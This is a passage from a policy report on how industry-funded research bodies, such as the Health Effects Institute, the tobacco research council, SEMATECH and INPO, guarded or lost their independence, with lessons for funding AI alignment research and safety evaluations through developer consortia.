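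Antitrust specialists are wary too. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of them whether companies need special protection to coordinate a slower release of new AI abilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from antitrust agencies would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another objected that the agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade off competition against safety.

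A consortium could avoid most of this trouble by testing models and publishing the results, leaving each developer to decide alone whether to release its model. Its legal position would be doubtful if members promised to delay releases until everyone had passed, to keep their models below an agreed level of ability, or to stop work because a rival's model had failed. Felstead's suggested amendment to the 1984 Act would permit temporary pauses after specific dangers were identified, under a process that others could review. Without such a change, a government would have a firmer legal basis for making developers stop than a consortium of their competitors would.

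## Can companies pay for research about their own products without steering it?

Since 1980, vehicle makers have helped pay the Health Effects Institute in Boston to study the harm that exhaust fumes do. The institute's other main funder is the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates the vehicle makers. According to *About HEI*, the institute has funded more than 390 projects. Some have supported stricter limits on pollution, but the companies have kept paying.

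Greenbaum (2022), then the institute's president, recalled in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* that the institute grew out of mutual distrust between vehicle companies and the EPA. A 1977 law required the companies to test the health effects of their emissions, and each side produced defensive studies that the other dismissed. The head of the agency and the companies' chief executives then agreed to create a body whose results both sides could believe. The distrust probably helped keep the institute independent, because each funder had reason to protest if the other gained control.

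### From the five-year plan to publication

The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of the Health Effects Institute's board, none of whom can be affiliated with a sponsor. The board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. The Research Committee chooses and supervises studies, and the Review Committee judges the finished work. The table shows how a study moves through this process, based on the institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) and *Conflict of Interest Policies*.

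| Stage | Who decides | What sponsors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year plan | Staff and committees draft it, and the board approves it | Suggest topics and comment on drafts |
| Call for applications | Research Committee | Comment on the draft |
| Choice of studies | Outside experts score applications, the Research Committee recommends some, and the board approves them | Nothing, and they may not apply |
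| Supervision | Research Committee, with independent auditors for some studies | Normally nothing, but their employees may join site visits |
| Review | Outside experts advise the Review Committee | Nothing for ordinary studies, but their employees may review some special reports |
| Publication | Review Committee approves the report, and the board approves the process | Nothing |

Sponsors have the most influence at the start. Planning for 2025–2030 took about two years, and the institute consulted its sponsors along with scientists and other groups. It gave weight to topics that mattered for upcoming regulations or new technology. Sponsors also use the plan to decide whether to renew their funding for five years, so the institute has good reason to include subjects they care about. After renewing, however, a sponsor that dislikes a finding in the second year has no scheduled funding decision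 for another three years.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) keeps the two committees separate because people who chose a study may want it to look successful. *HEI's Research and Review Processes* explains that the Research Committee's involvement ends when the researchers submit their final report. The Review Committee then writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which HEI publishes with the complete findings. Researchers can also publish in journals, but they must give HEI a report of every analysis they performed. HEI therefore publishes studies that find no effect, even if no journal accepts them.

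The strategic plan states that sponsors "play no role in the selection, oversight, or review of the research". That is slightly too strong, given the exceptions for site visits and special reports. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* lists employees of ExxonMobil, the American Petroleum Institute and the EPA among that year's reviewers for its separate energy programme, which covers oil and gas production. All three sponsor or support the institute. The reviewers only advise, and the institute discloses their names but not which documents each person reviewed.

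### Rechecking the Harvard and Cancer Society studies

The institute's best-known project grew out of a dispute over two studies of fine particles, which are pollution particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. In the Harvard Six Cities Study, researchers followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A second team used American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults and found a death rate 17% higher in the most polluted of 50 cities than in the least polluted.

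In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these studies to set new limits on fine particles. Industry representatives and members of Congress demanded the original data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard and the Cancer Society asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis and offered to give the analysts it chose full access to the data.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how it made the project acceptable to both sides. Most of the important decisions came before anyone had seen a result:

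1. The board appointed nine experts to oversee the work and considered nobody who had taken part in either study.
2. In June 1997, 75 people, including critics of the studies and the original researchers, met to discuss what to check. An advisory group from industry, government, universities and nonprofits later commented on the plan.
3. Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The experts looked for close ties to the original researchers, work for advocates on either side and authorship of the EPA's own review of the evidence. They chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.
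4. A written agreement in March 1998 let the original researchers keep ownership of their data. Krewski's team had to hold the data on a secure computer system and return or destroy them afterwards. The original researchers could publish comments but could not join the analysis.
5. The team presented its plan for public comment in April 1998.

Both sides could therefore raise their suspicions in advance, and neither could choose the answer.

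Auditors first compared a sample of the original records with the data the researchers had analysed and found a few errors, which made no material difference. Krewski's team then repeated the original calculations. For the Six Cities Study, it obtained a relative risk of 1.28 (a death rate 28% higher in the most polluted city) instead of the original 1.26. For the Cancer Society study, it obtained 1.18 instead of 1.17.

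The second part of the project tested whether other reasonable methods would change the result. Adding information on exercise, lung function and marital status made little difference. Three other checks weakened the association without removing it:

- Pollution fell during the Six Cities Study. When the team took this into account, the association dropped substantially but remained statistically significant.
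- Neighbouring cities often have similar air and similar death rates, perhaps because their residents live in similar ways. If analysts treat each city as separate evidence, they can overstate both the effect and their confidence in it. Adjusting for this reduced the estimates from the Cancer Society data.
- Sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, was also associated with deaths. Including it reduced the apparent effect of fine particles.

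Krewski's team concluded that more than one part of the pollution mixture might be responsible. The reanalysis supported the EPA's case but also gave the companies some grounds for caution, as one would hope from a body that neither payer controlled. It could not fix the limits of the original designs, since six cities are a small sample. The institute later published an extended analysis of the Cancer Society data. DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009) reports that this analysis confirmed the risk and suggested that the effect on deaths from heart disease might be much larger than researchers had thought.

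### What critics still object to

The argument over access to the data continued after the reanalysis. In 2013 a House committee subpoenaed the EPA for data from both studies, and in 2018 the agency proposed a rule that could have kept it from using research whose data were not public. The EPA was the Health Effects Institute's largest public funder, but the institute still objected that the rule could exclude strong studies, according to its *Annual Report 2020*. A federal court struck down the final rule in 2021.

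The epidemiologist James Enstrom analysed early Cancer Society data and reported in 2017 finding almost no link between fine particles and deaths. He accused the earlier teams of choosing their pollution measurements selectively. Krewski and the original researchers rejected the accusation and pointed to their later analyses, which followed more people for longer and used better estimates of pollution. Those analyses are stronger evidence than Enstrom's, but the exchange shows that a trusted intermediary cannot persuade everyone.

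Critics who favour stricter regulation can object that careful science gives companies time. The reanalysis took three years from the search for a team to publication. In 1999 an institute panel judged that the available studies of diesel exhaust and lung cancer were of very limited use for calculating the size of the risk. In 2015 another panel judged newer studies more favourably. Both judgments may have been right, but a company that wants to delay regulation can benefit from an honest statement that the evidence is weak. The institute also declines to recommend policies, because its board fears people would read its later findings as a defence of those recommendations.

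A harder objection is that sponsors may keep the institute from commissioning some studies at all. Separate review can't correct for a missing study, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the institute rejected a topic on its merits or because a sponsor disliked it. The latest five-year plan is a good example, although the sponsor in that case may have been the government rather than a company.

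### The EPA's cuts in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the new administration began closing EPA science projects that touched on climate change and environmental justice, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *An EPA Researcher Details the Agency’s Assault on Science* (2026). The EPA fired Thomas Luben, an air quality researcher who had worked there for 18 years, after he objected. In July 2025 the agency announced it would close its Office of Research and Development, the first EPA office listed in the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors*.

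The Health Effects Institute's board approved its new plan in March 2025, during these changes. The draft, *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2024), had a theme called "Reducing Environmental Inequities". The final version renamed the theme "Advancing Environmental Health of Communities", replaced "historically marginalized communities" with "rural and urban communities", and dropped a proposed assessment of federal spending on environmental justice. It also narrowed the work on climate and left broader questions about climate and health to others.

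It is hard to know how much of this was political. The institute had always intended to cut the draft, which it had described as more ambitious than any organisation could manage. Much of the substance survived, including research on people who face several kinds of pollution at once. But the timing is suspicious, and the plan includes no explanation for the changes. Outsiders could at least notice them because the institute had published the draft.

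The institute's accounts show no clear drop in EPA funding up to June 2025. The table's figures are in millions of dollars, for years ending in June. The industry column may include some money for energy research.

| Year | EPA grant for the core programme | Industry contributions | EPA's share of these two | EPA contracts for energy research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 53% | 0.5 |
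| 2020 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 36% | 0.5 |
| 2024 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 45% | 2.4 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 30% | 5.1 |

The core grant fell by almost half in 2025, but it had also fallen by half in 2020. A new five-year plan replaced the old one in both years, so the timing of grants may explain much of the drop. EPA contracts for energy research more than doubled in 2025, and the agency's total payments rose from $6.7 million to $7.4 million. The EPA has also made a grant towards the 2025–2030 plan, according to HigherGov, a website that tracks federal awards.

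The danger is that the EPA could lose funding. The administration proposed cutting the agency's fiscal 2026 budget by 54.4%, according to *Burning Down the EPA* (2025) by EDGI, a research network critical of the administration. Congress provided $8.8 billion instead, but the White House then asked for $4.2 billion for 2027, according to the advocacy group Just Climate's *Highlights from FY 27 EPA Budget Proposal*. Earthjustice and NYU Law's *Environmental Groups Probe EPA’s Abrupt Halt to Scientific Report on Cumulative Impacts* (2026) also describes how the agency stopped a multi-year research contract partway through, without public explanation. The research was on the combined effects of pollution and other health threats.

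The institute could not absorb such a decision for long. It ran a deficit of $2.5 million in the year to June 2025 and $2.2 million the year before. Its unrestricted reserves of $2.1 million would cover about seven weeks of spending. If the EPA left, the vehicle makers could fund a smaller programme, but the institute would then depend mainly on the companies whose products it studies.

### How cigarette companies chose the questions

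Cigarette companies had tried funding such research alone. In January 1954 they placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 American newspapers, promising to support research into smoking and health. The body they created became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. It spent roughly $300 million over four decades, mostly on grants to university scientists. A board of outside scientists reviewed the applications.

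Many of the grants paid for competent research on subjects such as heredity, viruses and the basic biology of cancer. Few addressed how much harm cigarettes did, the question that mattered most to smokers. The companies could cite the programme as evidence that they took the issue seriously, and could use its unanswered questions to argue that the science was unsettled.

This could work even when the scientists disagreed with the companies. Cummings and colleagues (1991) surveyed researchers who held grants from the council in 1989. An overwhelming majority of the 77 who replied believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases. Their papers could be accurate while the programme as a whole misled the public.

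The companies could also steer research more forcefully when they needed to. Their lawyers chose "special projects" that bypassed the scientific board, often to support researchers who might testify for the industry. In the early 1970s Freddy Homburger found cancers of the larynx in hamsters exposed to smoke. He later testified that the council had changed his grant to a contract so that it could control publication, and had pressed him not to use the word "cancer".

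The council closed under a 1998 legal settlement between the companies and American states. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades and that the council had been part of the scheme. The council's scientific board gave some protection against bad research but none against a programme designed to avoid the main question.

### Officials who went looking for alcohol money

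Public officials can also invite industry influence. NIH planned a $100 million trial to test whether one alcoholic drink a day protects against heart disease and diabetes. For roughly six years, about 7,800 people aged 50 or over would either have a daily drink or abstain. Five alcohol companies, including Anheuser-Busch InBev, Heineken and Diageo, pledged $67.7 million through the Foundation for the NIH, the same nonprofit that manages the Accelerating Medicines Partnership.

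The foundation was supposed to keep the companies away from the research, but the important conversations took place before it received any money. The New York Times reported in March 2018 that officials and scientists had met industry executives in 2013 and 2014 and presented the trial as a chance to show that moderate drinking was safe. NIH policy forbids employees from soliciting donations.

An NIH review found that officials had worked with the industry and a favoured research team while planning the trial, hidden some of these contacts from colleagues and given that team an advantage in the competition for funding. The reviewers also criticised the trial because it could detect a benefit to the heart but was too small and too short to measure important harms such as cancer.

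A rough calculation shows how the trial could have missed an increase in breast cancer. If half of the participants were women, each group would contain about 1,950 of them. At a rate of 3 breast cancers per 1,000 women a year, around 35 women in the abstaining group would develop the disease in six years. If a daily drink raised the risk by 10%, the drinking group would have three or four more cases, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The researchers could have analysed the data perfectly and still reported a benefit without detecting the harm.

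Francis Collins, the NIH director, ended the trial in June 2018, when it had enrolled 105 people. The reviewers feared that nobody would trust the results. The companies had not falsified anything, and there were no findings yet to suppress. To prevent this kind of capture, an intermediary would have to not only handle the money but also control, or at least record, contacts between sponsors and the people who design the research.

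### What sponsorship does to published results

The tobacco and alcohol cases are notorious, so they can't show how often company money affects research. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) is a better guide. This review for Cochrane, an international network that summarises medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding.

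Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the treatment worked, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.37. They were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies to do so. There was too little evidence on side effects to show a difference in either direction.

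Conclusions also matched the results less often in sponsored studies, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). For example, a company's researchers might find a small benefit but call the drug an important advance.

Sponsored studies scored no worse on most of the usual measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and slightly better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Much of the bias may therefore enter earlier, when a company chooses the rival drug, the dose or the outcome to measure. Heres and colleagues (2006) examined head-to-head trials of newer drugs for schizophrenia and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of company-funded comparisons. Trials of the same two drugs could thus reach opposite results when different companies funded them.

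Some of the gap in the Cochrane review could reflect better drug candidates rather than bias, because nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random and companies may prefer to test drugs they already have good reason to expect will work. The papers also defined sponsorship differently, from paying for the whole trial to supplying free drugs. The review compared company funding with other funding, so it can't show how much of the gap would remain if an independent body chose the researchers and published everything. No comparable review has measured that for arrangements like the Health Effects Institute.

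### Five safeguards and what each leaves open

The Health Effects Institute combines five protections that the tobacco and alcohol projects lacked or had only in part. The table matches these protections to the three forms of capture, which are control over the questions, the researchers and publication.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced payers | One side dictating the questions | Topics that both sides would rather avoid, and the loss of one payer |
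| Multi-year money | Quick punishment for an unwelcome publication | Pressure as renewal approaches |
| Independent selection | Sponsors choosing friendly researchers | Calls for applications that favour a certain answer |
| Separate review | Conclusions that flatter sponsors or protect the people who chose the study | Sound studies of unimportant questions |
| Duty to publish | Suppression of finished work | Studies that nobody commissions or that stop early |

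Carmakers' funding of emissions research shows why it matters to balance company money with public money. Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler helped fund the Health Effects Institute in Boston, whose research they could not withhold. In the same years, they also paid for a separate European research group that had no public partner. In 2014 that group commissioned an experiment in which monkeys breathed diesel exhaust from a Volkswagen fitted with software to cheat emissions tests. The group closed in 2017 without publishing the experiment.

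Equal contributions don't prevent steering if the public funder wants the same answer as the companies. The officials behind the drinking trial wanted it to go ahead and needed industry money to pay for it, so they had little reason to resist the sponsors. An AI safety consortium could have the same problem if its government partner also wanted to promote the country's AI companies. A third funder with different interests, such as a philanthropy or an insurers' group, would help.

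A five-year funding promise that depends on annual appropriations protects a consortium much less than money it already holds. The Health Effects Institute has seven weeks of unrestricted reserves, which looks thin for a body that might have to publish something its funders dislike. Reserves equal to a year's spending, about $16 million for an organisation of its size, would be safer.

Independent selection requires more than an outside administrator. The Foundation for the NIH did not prevent officials from favouring a research team. An administrator can also disappear, as happened with the one running the AI Safety Fund, a grant programme that AI companies support. A standing committee would be safer if it wrote the calls for applications, judged the applications, and had members whom the sponsors could not appoint or remove.

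Separate review and a duty to publish are the cheapest safeguards. The Health Effects Institute spent about $400,000 on scientific review in the year to June 2025, less than 3% of its budget. Publication and communication cost another $2.1 million. The duty to publish should also cover studies that end early, including the reason they ended. Otherwise a sponsor that can't suppress a report could still gain by having the project cancelled before the report is written.

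All five safeguards are weakest at preventing sponsors from controlling which questions get studied. Three of them take effect only after somebody has decided what to study, and even a balanced group of funders can agree to avoid a subject. Besides reserving money for independent proposals, a consortium could publish every topic that a sponsor proposed or opposed, with the committee's reasons for accepting or rejecting it. The tobacco companies would have found it much harder to hide their purpose if the public had been able to see that the council kept funding work on heredity and avoided work on the effects of smoking.

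The institute's record is encouraging for AI, but its scientists have an advantage that AI researchers lack. Vehicle makers can't stop anyone from measuring the air beside a road or buying a truck to test. A frontier developer can refuse access to an unreleased model even after it has paid its dues, and none of the five safeguards would prevent that. The developer would have to commit to providing access for as long as it commits to providing money, and an independent committee would have to decide which researchers could use that access.

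## Did consortia change how their industries behaved?

Good research changes an industry only if companies act on it. The Health Effects Institute's studies affected vehicle makers mainly through the EPA, which could use the findings to set pollution limits. In other industries, chip makers agreed on common technical targets, bone researchers persuaded a drug regulator to accept a new measurement, and nuclear plant operators began to inspect one another. American car makers joined a partnership with a clear goal, ample money and regular outside reviews, but they never sold the car they set out to develop.

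### The chip industry's shared timetable

A chip factory needs dozens of technologies to improve together. A machine that prints finer patterns is of little use without suitable materials and measuring tools, and each supplier hesitates to invest unless it expects the others to be ready. From 1992 the American industry addressed this with a "roadmap", a forecast of what each part of the process would have to achieve and by what year.

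Spencer and Seidel describe in *International Technology Roadmaps* how the chip industry wrote its roadmap. In November 1992, Gordon Moore of Intel led a three-day meeting in Texas of about 200 people from companies, universities and government. Eleven working groups, covering areas such as printing and packaging, had already circulated drafts. The groups assumed that chips would keep improving at the historical rate for another 15 years and worked out what each technology would need to keep up. They also set a 1998 target of $3.80 to process a square centimetre of silicon and allotted 35% of that, or $1.33, to printing.

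The roadmap cost about $1 million a year to produce, and anyone could get a copy for free. SEMATECH reorganised its research around it, and the US government used it to help set funding priorities.

The roadmap included dates, so we can check whether companies kept to them. The table compares the dates in the 1994 edition with each chip generation's arrival date, derived from *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004). The industry names each generation after the size of a chip's smallest features in nanometres (billionths of a metre).

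| Generation | Date in the 1994 roadmap | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 250 nanometres | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nanometres | 2001 | 1999 |
| 130 nanometres | 2004 | 2001 |

Companies followed the sequence of sizes but beat the dates by a growing margin. This was partly deliberate, because SEMATECH had decided in 1992 to try to cut the time between generations from three years to two. The industry adopted the faster pace in its 1997 roadmap.

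In its 1999 roadmap, the industry planned to return to three-year intervals between chip generations, but companies introduced the 130-nanometre generation after two years. Some people in the industry wanted a slower pace because it would have been more profitable. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, explains that no company could easily slow down while its rivals might keep going. The roadmap helped chip makers speed up together but could not slow them down. AI developers that tried to use a similar document to agree on a slower pace would probably face the same problem.

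Competition may also explain the acceleration, since Korean and Taiwanese chip makers were growing stronger in the same years. Flamm suggests another possibility, that the roadmap worked mainly as an announcement. Once suppliers believed a faster pace was coming, they invested for it, which helped bring it about. He thinks it may be impossible to separate this effect from the effect of the detailed coordination.

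The roadmap also served some companies better than others. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's work, argues that he and his closest associates established the roadmaps, and that their skilful management of them helped Intel dominate the industry.

Flamm's arithmetic suggests a limit to how much the faster timetable could have mattered to customers. On past trends, each new generation cut the cost of a component, such as a transistor, to about 35% of its previous level. That is a fall of 30% a year if a generation takes three years, and 41% a year if it takes two. But prices of leading memory chips and microprocessors fell by more than 60% a year in the late 1990s. Flamm attributes much of the extra fall to temporary causes, such as intense competition and swings in demand.

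Moore gave a simpler example of why chip makers needed to coordinate, in a talk recorded in the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003). Chip makers wanted to replace 200-millimetre wafers with 300-millimetre ones, which have more than twice the area. Moore said they had to move in "lock step" because equipment suppliers could not afford to develop separate new machines for both sizes. But some suppliers complained that SEMATECH had started too early. They had followed the shared plan and invested in machines for the larger wafers before chip makers were willing to switch, so they bore the cost of the delay.

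### How a bone scan replaced fractures in drug trials

A company that wants to sell a drug for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, has usually had to show that the drug prevents fractures. Few patients break a bone in a given year, so the final trials typically need 10,000 to 16,000 people and often last three to five years. They can cost more than $500 million, according to *Proxy Praxis*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP.

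Measuring bone density with a scan takes less time and fewer patients, but regulators had good reason to distrust it. In an earlier trial, fluoride had made patients' bones denser without preventing fractures, because it also changed the bone's chemistry and made it more brittle.

In 2013 a group of academics started a project called SABRE to find out whether density could stand in for fractures with other drugs. They had support from the Foundation for the NIH, which runs a public-private Biomarkers Consortium. (A biomarker is a measurable sign of what is happening in the body.) They did not need new patients, because companies had measured bone density in virtually all their osteoporosis trials. The work went as follows:

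1. The researchers tracked down data from old trials. Most companies were willing to share, but some data had changed hands through mergers and licensing deals, and negotiating the legal terms took years.
2. They pooled the records of individual patients and compared how much each treatment raised bone density with how much it reduced fractures. The project eventually covered 52 trials and more than 160,000 patients, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*.
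3. In 2018 they applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), under a programme that Congress had created two years earlier. Once the FDA accepts a biomarker through this programme, any company can use it for the approved purpose without negotiating again.
4. The FDA accepted the measure on 19 December 2025.

At least one measure of bone density accounted for more than 65% of the variation in how well treatments prevented spine fractures, and the same was true for other fractures. The measure the FDA accepted is the percentage change in total hip density after 24 months, in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of a fracture (FDA 2025). IFP reports estimates that trials could now need only 500 to 1,000 patients and cost less than $100 million. It also expected trials to take under 18 months, which looks too optimistic because the FDA's measure requires 24 months of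 data.

The consortium's part in this decision is unusually clear. According to FNIH, the FDA was responding to FNIH's own request. Doctors had used density scans since the 1980s and the trial data already existed, but no company had pooled the data. SABRE did so over more than a decade with about $2 million, mostly from private sponsors. One large fracture trial costs about $500 million.

Free-riding kept the budget small. IFP found only five measures of this kind going through the FDA's programme. Two had private sponsors, and each sponsor owned the technology used to take the measurement.

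It is too early to know how much the decision will change drug development. In July 2025 the FDA, which by then had SABRE's evidence to rely on, had already allowed one company, Entera Bio, to use bone density in its final trials. The agency might have kept making exceptions for individual companies if it had not accepted the measure for everyone.

The new measure allows smaller trials, but these are worse at finding rare side effects. Merck tested its osteoporosis drug odanacatib on more than 16,000 women and abandoned it when a safety analysis showed a higher risk of stroke. Suppose a drug raises the number of strokes from 10 to 15 per 1,000 patients. In a trial of 16,000 people, half of them on the drug, about 120 of those taking it would have strokes, compared with 80 of the rest. In a trial of 1,000 people, the numbers would be seven or eight on the drug and five off it, too small a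 difference to reveal the risk.

SABRE gave companies a cheaper way to test their products, so they had good reason to welcome the result. They might have cooperated much less if the research had been likely to make approval harder. An AI safety evaluation that could delay a model's release would be closer to research that makes approval harder.

### Nuclear operators that grade one another

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission concluded that obeying government rules was not enough and urged the industry to set and police its own standards. That year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a self-regulatory organisation that sets and enforces rules for its members. Every company licensed to operate a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO, and its board consists of its own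 chief executive and those of member companies. The companies support INPO because an accident at one company's plant would hurt them all.

INPO explains its methods in a national safety report published by the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Inspectors visit each plant about every two years. The larger reviews usually involve 18 to 25 people, including experts from other companies' plants. Inspectors watch operators respond to simulated emergencies, examine areas such as maintenance and training, and compare what they see with standards that often go beyond the law. After its own visits, INPO scores the plant from 1 to 5 and tells the company's chief executive the results.

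Poor results bring closer monitoring and sometimes a recovery plan. If a company does not respond, INPO can take the matter to its board of directors and eventually suspend its membership. But INPO has no legal authority over its members, as GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) points out, so it can't fine them or close a plant.

Insurance adds a financial incentive to score well. INPO sends its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer sponsored by the nuclear companies, and the results affect how much members pay. The insurer has a direct interest in knowing which plants are likely to break down because it covers damage to plants and part of the cost of replacing their electricity during a shutdown.

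The NRC backs this system with powers INPO lacks. It licenses plants, inspects them independently and can penalise companies that break the rules. When INPO discovers a problem that the law requires a company to report, it tells the company first. If the company fails to report a violation, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

When an industry inspects itself, the risk is that its regulator will do less. GAO found no evidence in 1991 that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but in 1982 the NRC had reduced one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work.

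About 12 times in two years, the NRC had also decided against sending the industry a safety notice because INPO had already sent a warning. INPO's warnings, unlike the NRC's notices, are not public, so people living near the plants had less information. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had done.

INPO defends its secrecy by arguing that staff speak more frankly when they know their comments will stay private. Its officials told GAO that publication would make companies defensive and encourage them to aim for the legal minimum. That is plausible, but the secrecy also means outsiders can't check whether INPO grades its own members generously.

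American nuclear plants have improved a great deal since 1979. INPO reports that the median plant can now produce more than 93% of its maximum output, that workers' radiation doses are near record lows, and that far fewer plants get poor scores. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every operator is a member and there is no comparison group. The airlines' safety programme has the same problem. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from NEI, the industry's trade association, credits the companies and the NRC as well as INPO. Companies also earn more when their reactors run without interruption, so they had a reason to improve even without INPO.

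It is hard to tell whether INPO's narrower campaigns work. When INPO sees a worrying trend, it can issue recommendations that members must follow, and it says that several trends then reversed. But it acts when a problem is unusually bad, and such problems often ease by themselves. For example, emergency reactor shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO and its members responded with several corrective measures. A later fall could come from those measures or from a return towards the average.

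### The 80-mile-per-gallon car

President Bill Clinton and the heads of Ford, Chrysler and General Motors announced the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles in September 1993. They wanted to develop a family car with up to three times the fuel economy of existing models, or about 80 miles per gallon, without making it smaller, slower, dirtier, less safe or more expensive. *Rethinking the Car of the Future*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that they planned to spend at least $1 billion over ten years, split evenly between the government and the companies.

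The government spent $1.4 billion, more than 99% of it on research in federal energy laboratories, according to the trade magazine Work Truck. The Congressional Research Service's *The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles* explains that the government redirected much of this money from existing programmes. The companies' half may also have included research they were already doing. Some critics called the programme "corporate welfare", saying it paid for research that the companies would otherwise have funded themselves.

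The partners met their early deadlines. In 1997 they narrowed the list of technologies, and all three companies chose diesel-electric hybrids. In early 2000 they presented three concept cars, the Ford Prodigy, the GM Precept and the DaimlerChrysler ESX3, with projected fuel economy of 60 to 80 miles per gallon, according to Access Magazine. A National Research Council committee reviewed the programme every year.

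The companies were then supposed to build prototypes suitable for mass production by 2004, but they never did. Under President George W. Bush, the government dropped the deadline for reaching 80 miles per gallon and replaced the partnership in January 2002 with FreedomCAR, a programme that concentrated on hydrogen fuel cells. None of the three concept cars went into production.

Fuel was too cheap in America for many buyers to pay extra for such a car. Over 12,000 miles, a car that gets 80 miles per gallon instead of 27 saves about 300 gallons. At $1.50 a gallon, roughly the American price in 2000, the owner saves $450 a year. At $4, the owner saves $1,200. A WardsAuto columnist argued that the technology made more sense in Europe and Japan, where fuel cost more than $4 a gallon.

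Environmental groups complained that the partnership had given politicians an excuse not to tighten fuel-economy rules. In his 1992 campaign, Clinton had supported raising the required average for new cars to 40 miles per gallon by 2000, but it stayed at 27.5 for the rest of the decade. The timing fits the complaint, but tighter rules also had powerful opponents. Senators had blocked an increase in 1990, and from late 1995 Congress used annual spending laws to forbid the Transportation Department from raising the standard. The partnership may have made it easier for Clinton not to push for a higher standard in his first two years, but he would probably have struggled to get one even if he had tried.

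Defenders of the partnership, which excluded Toyota and Honda, argue that it had a useful effect abroad. The transport researcher Daniel Sperling, among others, suggested that fear of an American breakthrough pushed the two companies to develop hybrids faster. Toyota began selling the Prius in Japan in December 1997, and Honda brought the Insight to the United States two years later, shortly before the three American concept cars appeared.

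The partnership may have changed the industry mainly by alarming the Japanese companies it left out. The timing makes this plausible, since Toyota started work on the project that became the Prius in 1993, the year Clinton announced the partnership. But expensive fuel at home and California's strict emissions rules also gave Japanese companies reasons to build cleaner cars.

### When companies had to follow

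The car partnership had a goal as precise as any in the chip roadmap, so a measurable target is not enough. The partnership lacked a penalty for failing to produce the car. Buyers did not demand the car, the law did not require it, and each of the three American companies could see that the other two were not about to sell one. In the other cases, a company that ignored the new norm had something to lose.

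| Case | What a company lost by ignoring the norm | What else could explain the change |
|---|---|---|
| Chip roadmap | Sales to rivals with newer chips | Foreign competition |
| Bone density in drug trials | The chance to run cheaper trials | Very little in the FDA's decision, but its effect on later trials is unknown |
| Nuclear inspections | Money through higher premiums, and standing with other companies | Government regulation and the profits from reliable plants |
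| 80-mile-per-gallon car | Almost nothing | Fuel prices and emissions rules, in the case of Japanese hybrids |

The main pressure on each consortium's members came at least partly from outside the consortium. Chip makers already competed to bring out smaller chips, drug companies already needed the FDA's approval, and nuclear operators already had a regulator and strong reasons to fear another accident. The consortia supplied things such as dates, measurements and scores, through which these pressures could affect what members did.

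The evidence that a consortium had an effect of its own is strongest when it did a specific job that nobody else was doing, as SABRE did. The effects of the roadmap and INPO are harder to separate out because nearly all the leading companies took part while competition or regulation was also pushing them in the same direction. INPO probably did improve safety, since it inspects plants closely and its scores matter a lot to executives, but we can't tell from the national figures by how much.

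Most of these changes also made companies more profitable, or at least helped them keep up with their rivals. INPO comes closest to an exception, because it asks members to do more than the law requires, with the backing of an insurer and a regulator.

AI developers already have reason to adopt alignment methods that improve their products, but they would have less reason to act on a safety evaluation that could delay a release. For them to act on one, someone outside the consortium would have to use the results, perhaps a regulator deciding whether to allow a release, an insurer setting a premium or a large customer choosing between models.

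## Which structure could fund alignment research with developers' money?

Developers could pay for more alignment research, but it is hard to take their money without also letting them decide what researchers study. Three funds have tried since 2023, and none has all the protections that keep the Health Effects Institute independent of vehicle makers.

### How the Alignment Project chooses its grants

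The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads the Alignment Project, the largest of the three. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million and partners that included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Canada's AI Safety Institute and several philanthropies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and for computing, and AWS promised up to £5 million worth of computing. Private investors could also buy shares in companies that planned to sell alignment products.

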